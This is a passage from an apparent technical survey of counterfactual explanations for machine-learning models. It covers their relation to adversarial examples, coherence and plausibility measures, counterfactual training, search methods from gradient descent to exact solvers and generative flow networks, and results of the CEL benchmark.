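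He also points to a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input with a different decision, whereas an attack can use a more distant one. Distance matters to an explanation because a more distant input may include changes that had no effect on the decision. If one of those changes is to the applicant's gender, for instance, she may wrongly believe that her gender affected the outcome. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view as making adversarial examples a subset of counterfactuals, but he does not draw that conclusion, because of this second difference.

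The altered photograph is adversarial by Freiesleben's test because it still shows a pedestrian. It is also a counterfactual if no nearer image changes the model's label. That verdict seems right, but it means the definition of a counterfactual alone will not keep such edits out of an explanation. The test also requires a true label, which many decisions lack. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, and there may be no single correct moment to brake. In those cases, one can still ask whether the edit changed anything in the situation that the input describes.

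Freiesleben also explains why the same objective yields sensible edits for loan data and adversarial ones for images. The training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images from different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input that the model labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike anything in training, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Loan data have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and a sparse edit often leaves those dependencies intact.

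### Four levels of coherence

To exclude such inputs, researchers set requirements for the edited input. They use words such as "coherent", "plausible", "realistic" and "feasible" for several different requirements, and an edit can meet one but not another.

**Valid encoding.** The edited input has to be a valid record in the data's format. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, Russell (2019) uses "coherent" to mean that a counterfactual is guaranteed to map back onto the original data structure. One of his data sets, from the credit-scoring company FICO, records the months since an applicant's last missed payment. The entry is either a number of months or a special code, such as −7 for no missed payments or −9 for no credit record. Changing −7 to −8 therefore changes the applicant's category, although it is numerically as small as a change from 7 months to 8.

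Statisticians usually split such a feature into several columns, one for the number and one yes-or-no column for each code. A linear model adds up the weighted columns whether or not their combination makes sense. A search can therefore switch on "no missed payments" and "no credit record" together and collect the benefit of both. Russell prevents this with a constraint for each feature $i$:

$$\sum_j d_{i,j}+d_{i,c}=1,\qquad d_{i,j},\,d_{i,c}\in\{0,1\}$$

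Here $d_{i,j}$ is 1 if the feature takes code $j$, and $d_{i,c}$ is 1 if it takes an ordinary number. Exactly one of these indicators is 1. Further constraints keep the number column at a fixed filler value unless $d_{i,c}$ is 1. The indicators must be whole numbers because the condition that the decision must change can otherwise make a fractional answer optimal, such as an applicant who is 40% "no credit record". Russell solves the whole problem with an integer-programming solver.

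**Physical and logical possibility.** A record can have a legal value in every column and still describe something that could not exist. The grade-point average of −1.6 from the law-school search is one example, since the column accepts any number. Limits on single features would catch that error, but catching an applicant aged 20 who has spent 15 years with the same employer takes a rule connecting age and years of employment. In the street scene, the corresponding error is a pedestrian whose body overlaps the van.

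**Likelihood under the data.** A 19-year-old who earns £400,000 a year and has never borrowed money could exist, but a lender would rarely see one. *Fair Recourse for All* calls an edited input plausible if its values fall within the range observed in the data and it is not an outlier. Altmeyer and colleagues are stricter and require the input to be likely among members of the target class, so that an applicant who follows the advice ends up resembling people who repaid their loans.

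This requirement suits advice better than testing. An engineer may need an unusual scene, such as a pedestrian in a diving suit, to learn whether a driving model responds to people or to ordinary clothing. She should know the scene is rare but has no reason to discard it.

**A coherent change includes its consequences for other features.** Suppose a 30-year-old applicant with a bachelor's degree would get the loan if she had a doctorate. Many 30-year-olds have doctorates, so the edited record is legal, possible and likely. The change is still incoherent if she has to earn the doctorate, because that takes years and she would be older when she finished. Detecting this problem requires comparing the edited record with the original.

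Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, write this down as a rule. If education rises, age must rise too, and if education stays the same, age must not fall:

$$\mathrm{ed}'>\mathrm{ed}\Rightarrow \mathrm{age}'>\mathrm{age}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ed}'=\mathrm{ed}\Rightarrow \mathrm{age}'\ge\mathrm{age}$$

As written, the rule places no condition on an applicant whose education falls, so it would accept someone who lost a degree and became younger. Handwritten rules tend to have such gaps, and someone has to think of each relationship. Markou and colleagues supplement their rules with a causal graph that a program infers from the data. Their method penalises the edited records if features without a direct link in the graph vary together. But such features often vary together in reality. If education affects income only through a person's job, for example, income will still rise with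 education.

Wachter and colleagues had similarly suggested, in passing, that a lender could calculate the effect of a higher income together with the career change that would produce it, making the counterfactual a realistic possible world. A driving simulator makes many of these linked changes automatically. When the engineer moves the pedestrian, the software redraws his shadow and the part of the wall he had been blocking, but it may not recalculate how an oncoming driver would have reacted to him.

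### Measuring plausibility

Rules can specify which inputs are possible and which changes follow from others, but the likelihood of an input must be estimated from data. Four kinds of measure are common, and each can give a good score to an unrealistic edit.

The simplest is the average distance from the edited input to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the data, which form the set $N_k(x')$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x')} d(x',z)$$

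With $k=1$, the altered photograph gets an excellent score if the original is in the data, because the two are almost identical. Comparing only with members of the target class avoids this, since real photographs of lamp posts are far from the altered one. Altmeyer and colleagues do this, but they average over a whole sample of the target class instead of the nearest few members, which creates a different problem when the class surrounds an empty region. If the data lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the average distance to the data is 1 from the centre and about 1.27 from a point on the circle, so the empty centre scores better than real data.

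They add a measure that compares the edited inputs with real ones as two populations, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v)$$

In this formula, $u$ and $u'$ are edited inputs, $v$ and $v'$ are real members of the target class, and $k$ is a function that is larger for more similar pairs. With the chosen $k$, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the formula would penalise a cluster of points in the empty centre, but it cannot show whether any particular edit is plausible.

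The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let $d_k(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x')=\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x')}\max\{d(x',z),\,d_k(z)\}\Big)^{-1}\qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x')}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x')}$$

A score near 1 means the point lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. If the neighbours are about 1 unit from one another and the new point is 5 units from all of them, its score is about 5. Because the score is relative, a tight group of bizarre points also gets scores near 1. Markou and colleagues define the score over the set of edited inputs, not the original data, so a program that kept producing nearly the same impossible applicant would score well.

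Readers also have to check whether a high score means normal or abnormal. *ACE* rejects every candidate on one side of a LOF threshold, but it describes scores above the threshold as normal, the reverse of the formula above.

An autoencoder offers another test. It is a pair of networks, an encoder $E$ that compresses an input and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds it. After training on real data it should rebuild familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a measure of strangeness:

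$$\lVert x'-D(E(x'))\rVert_2^2$$

The distance between an input and its autoencoder reconstruction is a poor detector of adversarial examples. If the autoencoder smooths away the tiny pixel changes and rebuilds the original photograph, this distance grows by at most the size of those changes, which is small by design. An autoencoder may also accurately rebuild a simple but unfamiliar image, such as a blank one, and blur an unusually detailed real photograph.

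A density model gives the most direct measure, the log-likelihood $\log p(x')$. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) combines Russell's encoding constraint with one such model, which builds a complicated distribution from weighted sums and products of simple ones. However, the point of highest density can be atypical. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the density is highest where every feature is exactly average, but almost all samples lie about 32 units from that point, where the log-likelihood is about 500 lower. A search that maximises likelihood therefore moves towards this atypical point. Likelihood also favours large groups in the data, so it may rank realistic options for someone from a small minority below those for the majority.

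None of these measures compares an edited input with the one it came from, so they cannot detect neglected consequences. Experiments by Markou and colleagues show how much this can matter. One of their data sets was Folktables, US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They checked how often several methods obeyed the rule about age and education.

| Method | Decision changed (%) | Features changed (average) | LOF (average) | Obeyed the age and education rule (%) |
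|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE (random search) | 93.2 | 1.53 | 1.04 | 10.0 |
| FACE | 100 | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.4 |
| C-CHVAE | 100 | 4.92 | 1.00 | 28.4 |
| REVISE | 100 | 4.81 | 1.00 | 40.3 |
| CEM | 54.6 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 57.6 |
| FCx, trained on the rule | 100 | 4.98 | 1.09 | 84.3 |

DiCE and FACE have LOF scores close to 1, yet at least 90% of their edits break the rule. FACE looks for edits along dense paths through the data, so its results may well resemble real people, but not people the original person could become. It is surprising for so few edits to follow the rule when the methods have no obvious reason to prefer younger people. The rates also come from the developers of a competing method, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution.

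FCx does best partly because its training penalises breaches of this rule, but about one in six of its edits still breaks it. A training penalty only makes breaches less common, although Markou and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing feasibility. Ruling out breaches requires a constraint that the search cannot violate, such as Russell's.

### Coherence against sparsity

A coherent change includes its consequences, so it alters more features. If a 30-year-old applicant earns a doctorate, her age also changes, and probably her savings and years of employment. A search that minimises the number of changed features is therefore biased towards the incoherent version, in which she receives the doctorate overnight and nothing else changes.

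The Folktables figures do not show how many extra features must change to keep a record coherent. DiCE changed 1.53 features on average and FCx changed 4.98, but C-CHVAE changed 4.92 and obeyed the rule only 28% of the time. Methods that generate a whole new record from a compressed code seem to alter many features whether or not the changes fit together. CEM changed the fewest features, but its average of 0.55 means that at least 45% of its outputs were identical to the input, and about the same share failed to change the decision. An unchanged record obeys the rule automatically, so sparsity and coherence scores need to be computed only over edits that change the decision.

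Part of the conflict comes from how people count changes. Markou and colleagues count every feature whose value changes. One could instead count only the edits someone made and treat the other changes as their results. If the engineer stops the rain in her simulator, she has made one edit, even though the road is now dry, the reflections are gone, and other cars are driving faster.

In Lewis's account of similarity between possible worlds, as Freiesleben summarises it, close worlds preserve the laws of nature and match the facts of our world for as long as possible, while differences in particular facts matter much less. By this standard, a world in which the applicant spends four years earning a doctorate and is then four years older is closer to ours than one in which she gains the doctorate without any time passing, because the second world breaks a law, even though it differs in fewer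 facts.

Counting only the edits has two drawbacks. First, it requires agreement on what causes what, and a careless or dishonest author could relabel any inconvenient change as a consequence. Second, it leaves out other changes in the model's input. When the rain stops, the car may speed up because the road is dry, the image is clearer, or the traffic is faster, and we can't tell which from the single edit. A report on an edit should therefore give both the number of edits, which measures how simple the imagined change is, and the number of features that differ, which indicates how many possible reasons remain.

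### Whether realism flatters the model

Every requirement so far removes inputs from the search. This leads to the main objection to coherence, which runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a model's decision should reveal what the decision depends on, including things it should not depend on.
2. Some models respond to patterns that no realistic edit would isolate, such as faint arrangements of pixels.
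3. A search confined to realistic inputs cannot return an edit that changes only such a pattern.
4. A model with this fault can therefore receive the same sensible-looking explanations as a model without it.
5. So readers of those explanations will think better of the faulty model than it deserves.

Adversarial examples are good evidence for the second premise, though it is disputed whether the patterns behind them occur in practice and are therefore relevant. Freiesleben describes work by Ilyas and colleagues in which adversarial examples arise from features in the training data that predict the label well but that people do not use. If that is right, a model may rely on these patterns in ordinary photographs, and a search limited to realistic changes would miss part of its everyday behaviour.

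The third premise is true by construction, and Altmeyer and colleagues accept the fourth. They point out that a method can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. REVISE, for example, searches the compressed code of an autoencoder trained on the data, so how its edits look depends on the quality of the autoencoder as well as on the model under study.

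The last step is weaker than the others. If moving the pedestrian two metres changes the car's decision, that is true of the car's model whatever other faults it has. But a set of sensible edits doesn't show that the model has no senseless dependencies, and the earlier warning about edits that leave race unchanged applies here too. A reader shown only realistic edits has little reason to suspect such dependencies, so the objection still applies to how people are likely to use the method.

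### Using the model's own idea of realism

One reply is to take the standard of realism from the model instead of from a separate network. ECCCo, an earlier method that Altmeyer developed with other colleagues, is based on the fact that any classifier can be reinterpreted as a rough model of its inputs. It assigns each input an *energy* for a class $y$, which is simply the negative of the classifier's raw score for that class:

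$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x,y)=-M_\theta(x)[y]$$

The model treats inputs with low energy as typical of the class. ECCCo adds a penalty for high energy to the usual terms for target error and distance. Altmeyer and colleagues call an edit faithful if it is likely under the model's own distribution for the target class, and plausible if it is likely under the real one. They state that ECCCo produces plausible edits if and only if the model has learned a realistic picture of the data. A model that had learned something strange would produce strange edits, which would be informative about what it had learned.

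This meets the objection better than a separate autoencoder does, but "faithful" here refers only to what the model treats as typical of a class, not to what one decision depended on. A linear classifier's score for a class also keeps rising as the input moves further in one direction, even far outside the data. Minimising energy alone would therefore lead the search to unrealistic inputs, so the distance term or limits on each feature have to constrain it.

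### Training a model to have realistic counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) go further and change the model. In counterfactual training, the program repeatedly searches for counterfactuals while the model is still learning, and uses them to correct it. For a sample of training inputs it picks a random target class, runs the search for a limited number of steps, and pairs each finished counterfactual $x'_{CE}$ with a real member $x^+$ of the target class. It then adjusts the model's weights to minimise

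$$\text{classification error}+\lambda_{div}\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+,y^+)-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'_{CE},y^+)\big]+\lambda_{adv}\,(\text{adversarial error})+\lambda_{reg}\,(\text{size of the energies})$$

The second term lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of the counterfactuals. As long as the search finds unrealistic edits, the model learns to treat them as less typical of the target class. Once the edits resemble real data, the two effects balance. The third term takes points from early in the search, before any feature has moved by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, and trains the model to keep the correct label for them. These points serve as adversarial examples, and obtaining them takes almost no extra computation.

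They compared this procedure with ordinary training of the same small neural networks on nine data sets. The largest reduction in implausibility, the 90% given in the paper's summary, was measured by MMD on an artificial data set of two concentric circles. The reductions on real data were smaller. Measured by average distance to the target class, implausibility fell by 10% to 11% on three tabular data sets (California house prices and two kinds of credit risk) and by 6% on images of handwritten digits. It did not change significantly on census income data. Measured by MMD, it fell by 25% to 63% on the four tabular sets, but the result for the digits was too noisy to interpret.

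On the circles data, points in the empty centre can score well on average distance, so the 59% improvement on that measure would be doubtful on its own. MMD does not have this flaw, and the improvement on it was even larger.

The new models were much more resistant to adversarial changes. On some data sets, these changes reduced the ordinary models' accuracy to almost zero, while the new models' accuracy fell far less. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on one of the credit data sets. This bears on the objection because it suggests that training removed some of the unrealistic dependencies instead of merely keeping them out of the explanations. The researchers tested only two standard attacks, with changes of up to 0.1 per feature, so other attacks might reveal remaining dependencies.

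Counterfactual training often lowered validity, the share of inputs for which the search changed the decision. Validity fell from 99% with ordinary training to 68% on the census data, and from 100% to 72% on the credit-card data. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that removing easy, unrealistic routes makes the search harder and that longer searches would succeed more often. That is reasonable, but the plausibility figures cover only valid edits. Some of the 10% improvement in plausibility on the credit-card data could come from leaving out the inputs for which the search failed, which may be the ones that would have needed the strangest edits.

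A comparison of searches used during training also supports the original objection. ECCCo generally gave the largest improvement, while REVISE gave smaller ones and was more likely to make the edits less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues had expected this, since a model can learn little from counterfactuals that depend largely on another network.

Counterfactual training does not address the last level of coherence. It can keep a feature within limits or stop it from changing, but Altmeyer and colleagues treat each feature separately and acknowledge that this ignores links such as the one between age and education. The method also applies only to models that choose among classes, so it would apply to a controller that chooses between braking and holding its speed, but not to one that outputs a steering angle.

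Retraining also cannot explain a decision that an existing model has already made. An engineer investigating why a car braked yesterday has to study the model that was driving it, which she can do using two searches. The first is limited to scenes that the simulator can produce, and it shows which objects in the street affected the decision. The second is unrestricted, and it shows how small a meaningless change can be and still alter the decision. If moving the pedestrian two metres makes the car hold its speed, and an invisible change to the pixels does too, she should report both results.

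## How counterfactual inputs are found, and how the methods compare

An engineer who has the weights of a driving model can calculate how its output responds to each feature of a scene. If she can only submit scenes and watch what the car does, she has to find a change that alters its decision by trial and error. Her access to the model limits which searches she can run, and each kind of search can miss changes that another would find.

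### Gradient descent

The gradient of a function lists how fast its output changes as each input increases. A gradient search calculates the gradient of Wachter and colleagues' objective, moves every feature slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats until further steps no longer lower it. It then raises $\lambda$, the weight on missing the target, and continues until the decision changes. This requires a model with a usable gradient and, in practice, access to its weights.

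Suppose a lender scores applicants by their income $u$, in units of £10,000, and their years in the current job $t$:

$$f(u,t)=0.2\,u+0.5\,\max(0,\;t-2)$$

The lender approves scores of at least 0.9. The second term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks that outputs zero until its input becomes positive, so time in the job counts only after the second year. An applicant who earns £20,000 and started her job a year ago scores 0.4, so the lender refuses her. The target score is 1, and the distance is L1, with £10,000 of income and one year in the job each counting as one unit.

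With $\lambda=5$, raising her income at first lowers the weighted target error by 1.2 per unit and adds 1 per unit to the distance, so the search raises it. At £25,000 the two rates are equal and the search stops. Doubling $\lambda$ moves the stopping point further each time:

| $\lambda$ | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £25,000 | 1 | 0.50 | Refusal |
| 10 | £37,500 | 1 | 0.75 | Refusal |
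| 20 | £43,750 | 1 | 0.875 | Refusal |
| 40 | £46,875 | 1 | 0.94 | Approval |

The search never changes her years in the job, $t$, because the ReLU outputs zero at one year and still does at 1.1 years, so the gradient with respect to $t$ is zero. But she would score exactly 0.9 with three years in the job and her present income. That edit has a distance of 2, compared with 2.69 for the one the search found. If pay in her profession stops at £40,000, the search reaches a score of only 0.8 and fails, although a valid edit exists.

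Starting the search from several points often helps. A start at two and a half years would have led to the better edit. But a failed gradient search doesn't show whether no counterfactual exists or the search got stuck. Gradient search works even less well on decision trees, because their output is constant between splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such searches sometimes fail. On German Credit, a standard data set of 1,000 loan applicants, the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues changed a neural network's decision in 84% of cases. ECCCo, which adds the energy term described earlier, did so in 79%.

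### Exact search

Exact search treats the model as a set of equations and inequalities. The program adds the condition that the decision must change and passes everything to a solver, which returns the closest input that meets all the conditions. In the lending example, a yes-or-no variable $z$ records whether the ReLU is on, and $h$ stands for its output. If nobody stays in a job for more than 40 years, four inequalities describe the unit completely:

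$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge t-2,\qquad h\le 38z,\qquad h\le t-2+2(1-z)$$

When $z=0$, the third inequality forces $h=0$. When $z=1$, the second and fourth force $h=t-2$. The solver then minimises $|u-2|+|t-1|$ subject to $0.2u+0.5h\ge 0.9$.

With $z=0$, only a change in income can alter the decision, and the smallest edit sets her income to £45,000, at a distance of 2.5. With $z=1$, the applicant has at least two years in the job, and the smallest edit sets that to three years and leaves her income unchanged, at a distance of 2. These are the only two cases, so the solver's result also proves that no edit has a distance below 2.

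Such a solver needs the complete model, and linear inequalities must be able to express that model. Bilkhoo and colleagues list linear classifiers, ReLU networks, and decision trees. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The solver can leave it out because the class with the highest raw score also has the highest probability. A rule such as "age must not fall" becomes one more inequality that every solution must satisfy. To get a second explanation, the user adds a constraint that excludes the first and solves again.

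Russell's method, whose encoding constraint came up earlier, belongs to this family. MACE, which Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, provides a similar guarantee. It converts the model into a logical formula, then uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance. For the applicant above, the solver would find one within 3 units, none within 1.5, one within 2.25 and none within 1.875. Further checks would narrow the range around the smallest distance, 2, to whatever precision the user wants.

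The drawback is computing time. Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable, so 100 of them allow about $10^{30}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but Bilkhoo and colleagues expect the approach to have difficulty with very large models. It is probably impractical for a driving network that takes camera images as input, but may be practical for a small policy that takes a list of positions and speeds.

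Exact search also exposes faults in the objective. Bilkhoo and colleagues tested neural networks on California house prices, where exact search found edits at an average distance of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for gradient search. But by their measure, the exact edits shifted about 27 times as much when the original input changed slightly. A small change in the input can make a different part of the decision boundary the nearest.

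CONFEX, the paper's own method, keeps the solver and adds a condition based on conformal prediction. This technique uses held-out data to give each input a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. CONFEX accepts an edited input only if its set contains only the target class. The main version calculates the sets separately for small regions of the data, because a rate that holds across the whole data set may fail in the sparse areas where a search tends to end up. On the housing data, the edits were ten times as far from the original as the exact minimum, but they were more plausible and far more stable. The chosen rate holds on average within a region, so it does not guarantee the result for any single edit.

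On German Credit, the exact edits appear to be worse, with an average distance of 1.69 against 0.40 for the gradient search. Bilkhoo and colleagues explain that methods can seem to beat the minimum because some of their edits do not change the decision, but this can explain only part of the gap. If 84% of the gradient edits were valid, the valid ones averaged at most 0.48, still far below 1.69. The gradient search probably also used category codes that no real applicant could have, which the exact search ruled out.

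### Sampling a black box

If the engineer can only submit inputs and read decisions, the simplest method is to try many inputs. The growing spheres method draws random points from a thin shell around the factual input and submits them to the model. If none gets a different decision, it moves to a shell farther out. Any edit it returns is valid because the model has already given it a different decision, but the random sample may have missed a closer one. A failed search also doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists.

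Random search becomes much less effective as the number of features grows. With two features and a straight decision boundary, a third of the points on a sphere centered on the input lie beyond the boundary if the sphere's radius is twice the input's distance to it. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image, practically none do, because a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary. Even if the radius is nine times that distance, only about one point in a thousand lies beyond the boundary. A random search on images therefore returns edits many times larger than necessary, if it returns any.

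*ACE* replaces blind sampling with a statistical model of the decision boundary. It first fits a Gaussian process to about 30 inputs and their decisions, which estimates the probability of each class at untested inputs and the uncertainty of that estimate. Then it submits the input with the largest expected improvement in the objective, updates the estimate and raises $\lambda$. For categorical features, it fixes some values at a time and compares the resulting cases.

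On a two-feature test problem, ACE needed 14 queries to find a counterfactual and growing spheres needed 501. The growing-spheres counterfactual was slightly closer to the original input (a distance of 0.59 against 0.68), but it changed both features, while ACE changed only one. For one patient in a diabetes data set, ACE averaged 71 queries over 100 runs and growing spheres averaged 28,013. On tic-tac-toe boards, growing spheres succeeded in 11% of runs for one position and never for another, even after a million queries. It did not have this problem on nursery-school applications, although those features are also all categorical.

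It is less clear whether growing spheres or ACE finds smaller edits. For the diabetes patient, growing spheres found an edit at a distance of 5.5 and ACE found one at 34.1, a gap that *ACE* describes as slight. But these distances add up raw units, so the features with the largest numbers dominate. In a second test on 100 random diabetes cases, with each feature divided by its standard deviation, ACE's edits were smaller on average (2.5 against 3.2). Using fewer queries can also lead to larger edits. On German Credit, BayCon, another search guided by a statistical model, used about 1,000 queries and found edits that changed one feature by one step. ACE used between 54 and 68 queries, but its edits were six to seven times as large.

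The number of queries a method needs matters when a company charges for each query or when each query requires a full simulator run, but much less when users have the model on their own computers.

### Searching a compressed code

The methods so far change the input directly, and nothing in them favours realistic inputs unless someone adds a term or a rule. Latent-space methods, such as REVISE and C-CHVAE, instead search the compressed codes described earlier. With an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, the search starts from the code $z_0=E(x)$ and solves

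$$\arg\min_{z}\ \lambda\,\big(f(D(z))-y'\big)^2+d\big(x,\,D(z)\big)\qquad\qquad x'=D(z)$$

Because the code is short, a small change to it can alter many pixels together, for example by moving a whole pedestrian. The engineer needs enough data to train the encoder and decoder. She also needs the model's gradient if she searches by following gradients, but only its decisions if she samples codes near $z_0$.

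A generative adversarial network (GAN) normally has a decoder but no encoder, so the search must first find a code that reproduces the factual input. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A search can add some noise to the factual image and then remove it, steering each step towards the new decision. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original scene.

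None of these methods guarantees a minimal edit, or any edit at all, and their edits are only as realistic as the decoder allows. The reconstruction $D(E(x))$ is rarely identical to $x$ even before the search changes the code, so some differences between $x$ and $x'$ may come from imperfect compression and have nothing to do with the decision. The engineer can measure this effect by running the model on $D(E(x))$ and comparing $x'$ with $D(E(x))$ instead of with $x$.

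*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. Across five data sets, C-CHVAE changed 94% to 98% of numerical features by more than 5% of their range.

### Building an edit one feature at a time

Furman and colleagues' CounterFlowNet changes an input one feature at a time. It starts from the factual input, picks a feature, picks a new value for it, and then either stops or picks another feature. It cannot change the same feature twice. In the main tests, each numerical feature has 64 possible values, so the method chooses an income the same way it chooses a job type.

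A generative flow network makes the choices. It learns to build objects step by step so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to a reward. An edit with twice the reward of another should come up twice as often. This suits the earlier case in which several edits tie for the smallest, because equally good edits should come up equally often.

Training adjusts the network until, for every sequence of steps, the two sides of this equation match:

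$$F(x)\prod_t P_F(a_t\mid s_t)=R(x')\prod_t P_B(a_t\mid s_{t+1})$$

$P_F$ is the probability of taking each step, $R$ is the reward, and $F(x)$ is a learned total for the factual input. The same edit can be built in several orders, such as changing income and then job, or job and then income. $P_B$ divides the edit's reward among these orders. Without it, edits with many changes would come up too often because there are more ways to build them.

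The reward multiplies four factors:

$$R(x')=R_v^{\lambda_v}\,R_d^{\lambda_d}\,R_p^{\lambda_p}\,R_s^{\lambda_s}$$

- Validity: $R_v=1-(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}})-\varepsilon$, limited to between 0 and 1. Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the model's probabilities for the original and the target class, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin.
- Proximity: $R_d=e^{-\lVert x'-x\rVert}$.
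- Plausibility: $R_p=e^{\min(0,\,1-\mathrm{LOF}(x'))}$, with the local outlier factor defined as before, so that ordinary inputs score about 1.
- Sparsity: $R_s=e^{-\max(k-1,\,0)}$, where $k$ is the number of changed features. The first change is free, and each later one divides the factor by about 2.7.

The exponents range from 0 to 1 and set how much each factor counts. An exponent of 0 removes the factor. For most of the mixed data, Furman and colleagues use 1 for validity, 0.8 for sparsity and 0.4 for the other two. They apply proximity only to numerical features and sparsity only to categorical features.

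Multiplication prevents a good score on one factor from making up for a very bad score on another. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, use addition instead in a similar step-by-step method. Their program gains 10 points for changing the decision and loses points for each changed feature and for distance. They measure distance by the angle between the two inputs, so doubling every feature would count as zero distance. The program moves a feature by a small fixed amount at each step, whereas CounterFlowNet sets the new value in a single step. Their main finding is that the program produces significantly more valid edits when it is given the model's current decision as it works.

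Furman and colleagues' validity formula gives partial credit to edits that leave the model's decision unchanged, although they say that such edits get a reward of zero and that multiplying the factors forces an edit to meet every criterion. With their usual margin of 0.1, an edit gets a validity factor of 0.7 even if the model still assigns a 60% probability to the original class. With two classes, the factor only reaches zero when that probability is at least 95%. The leniency is deliberate, because rewarding near misses helps the network learn which direction to move in. Some samples will therefore be invalid, and the program discards them at the end.

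In the first of two sets of tests, Furman and colleagues used only features that were categories or had four possible values. They compared methods on sparsity (here the share of features left unchanged) and diversity (the share of features on which two edits for the same person differ). CounterFlowNet had the highest harmonic mean of the two on all four data sets, and at least 99% of its edits were valid. On German Credit, it scored 51.7%, and the next best method scored 46.4%.

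This harmonic mean favours methods that change a moderate number of features. The random-search version of DiCE, a method designed to return several different edits, left 88% of the German Credit features unchanged, compared with 69% for CounterFlowNet. If each edit changes only 12% of the features, two edits can differ on at most 24% of them, so DiCE's harmonic mean could not have exceeded about 37%, however varied its edits were. DiCE is still the better choice for a reader who wants the sparsest edit.

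The second set of tests used five data sets with ordinary numerical features. CounterFlowNet made the smallest numerical changes on all five, and it changed the smallest share of numerical features by more than 5% of their range (19% to 38%, against 50% to 79% for DiCE). But it did worse on categorical features. On the credit data set Give Me Some Credit, it changed 63% of them, while DiCE changed 4%. DiCE also had the best plausibility scores on all five data sets, and CounterFlowNet had the worst of the four methods on two. These results come from a single training run per data set.

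Some of the published examples are incoherent. In one, a man of 25 gets a prediction of high income after his relationship status changes to "wife" while his sex stays male. In another, a borrower's age falls from 45 to 21. CounterFlowNet can prevent the second kind of error by removing every action that would lower someone's age, and this doesn't require retraining. In tests with such rules, every edit obeyed them and at least 97% were valid. But the rules that Furman and colleagues test restrict one feature at a time, so they would not prevent the first error, which involves a mismatch between relationship status and sex.

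A third example may reveal more about the model than about the search. The model changes a borrower's rating from high risk to low risk when his age rises from 45 to 56, he has one fewer credit line, and his record gains two payments that were 30 to 59 days late and three that were 60 to 89 days late. These changes would be absurd as advice, but if the extra late payments helped change the decision, an auditor would want to know.

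### What the CEL benchmark found

Papers that introduce a method usually test it on different data sets and models and against different competitors, which makes their results hard to compare. *CEL*, published in July 2026, runs 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 data sets, from census records and credit applications to handwritten digits. Thirteen of the data sets involve choosing a class and five involve predicting a number. For each task, the benchmark applies the methods to a linear model and a small neural network, and it repeats everything on five splits of the data.

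Ten of the methods explain single inputs. The published comparison on classification covers seven of them:

| Measure | Best | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | C-CHVAE and PPCEF | Artelt (most variable) |
| Distance | CADEX, then PPCEF and C-CHVAE | SACE (farthest) |
| Features changed | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | |
| Log-likelihood | PPCEF and C-CHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
| Average time | C-CHVAE (11.7 seconds) | CEGP (474.4 seconds) |

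As the link between explanations and attacks would suggest, CADEX (short for "constrained adversarial examples") makes the closest edits but achieves only moderate likelihood. DiCE changes the fewest features but also gives up likelihood. PPCEF, which includes the likelihood of the edited input in its search, looks like the best compromise in this table because it comes first or second on three measures.

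One reason to discount that result is that PPCEF optimises something very close to the measure *CEL* uses to score it. *CEL* measures plausibility as likelihood under a masked autoregressive flow, a type of density model, and PPCEF uses a flow model in its own search. Two of *CEL*'s four authors also helped to develop PPCEF. The scores may be correct, but a different plausibility measure could change the order. *CEL*'s conclusion credits SACE, which builds its edits from past cases, with the strongest fit to the data, although PPCEF and C-CHVAE score highest on log-likelihood.

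For models that predict a number, each method in the benchmark must raise the prediction by 20% of its range. The benchmark compares the method of Wachter and colleagues with CEARM, a search based on Bayesian optimisation. Both miss the target by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the input unchanged would miss by 0.2, so their average error is half the requested change. *CEL* calls the two methods' accuracy comparable and prefers the older Wachter method because it is nine times faster and its edits are more plausible. That preference is fair, but neither method reliably reaches the target.

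The remaining methods look for one change that works for many people. AReS applies a single fixed change to everyone and succeeded in only 17% of cases on census data. GLOBE-CE changes everyone's input in one direction but varies the size of the change, and its validity was close to perfect. GLANCE does nearly as well with one change per group, but that change produces unusual inputs for people at the edge of the group.

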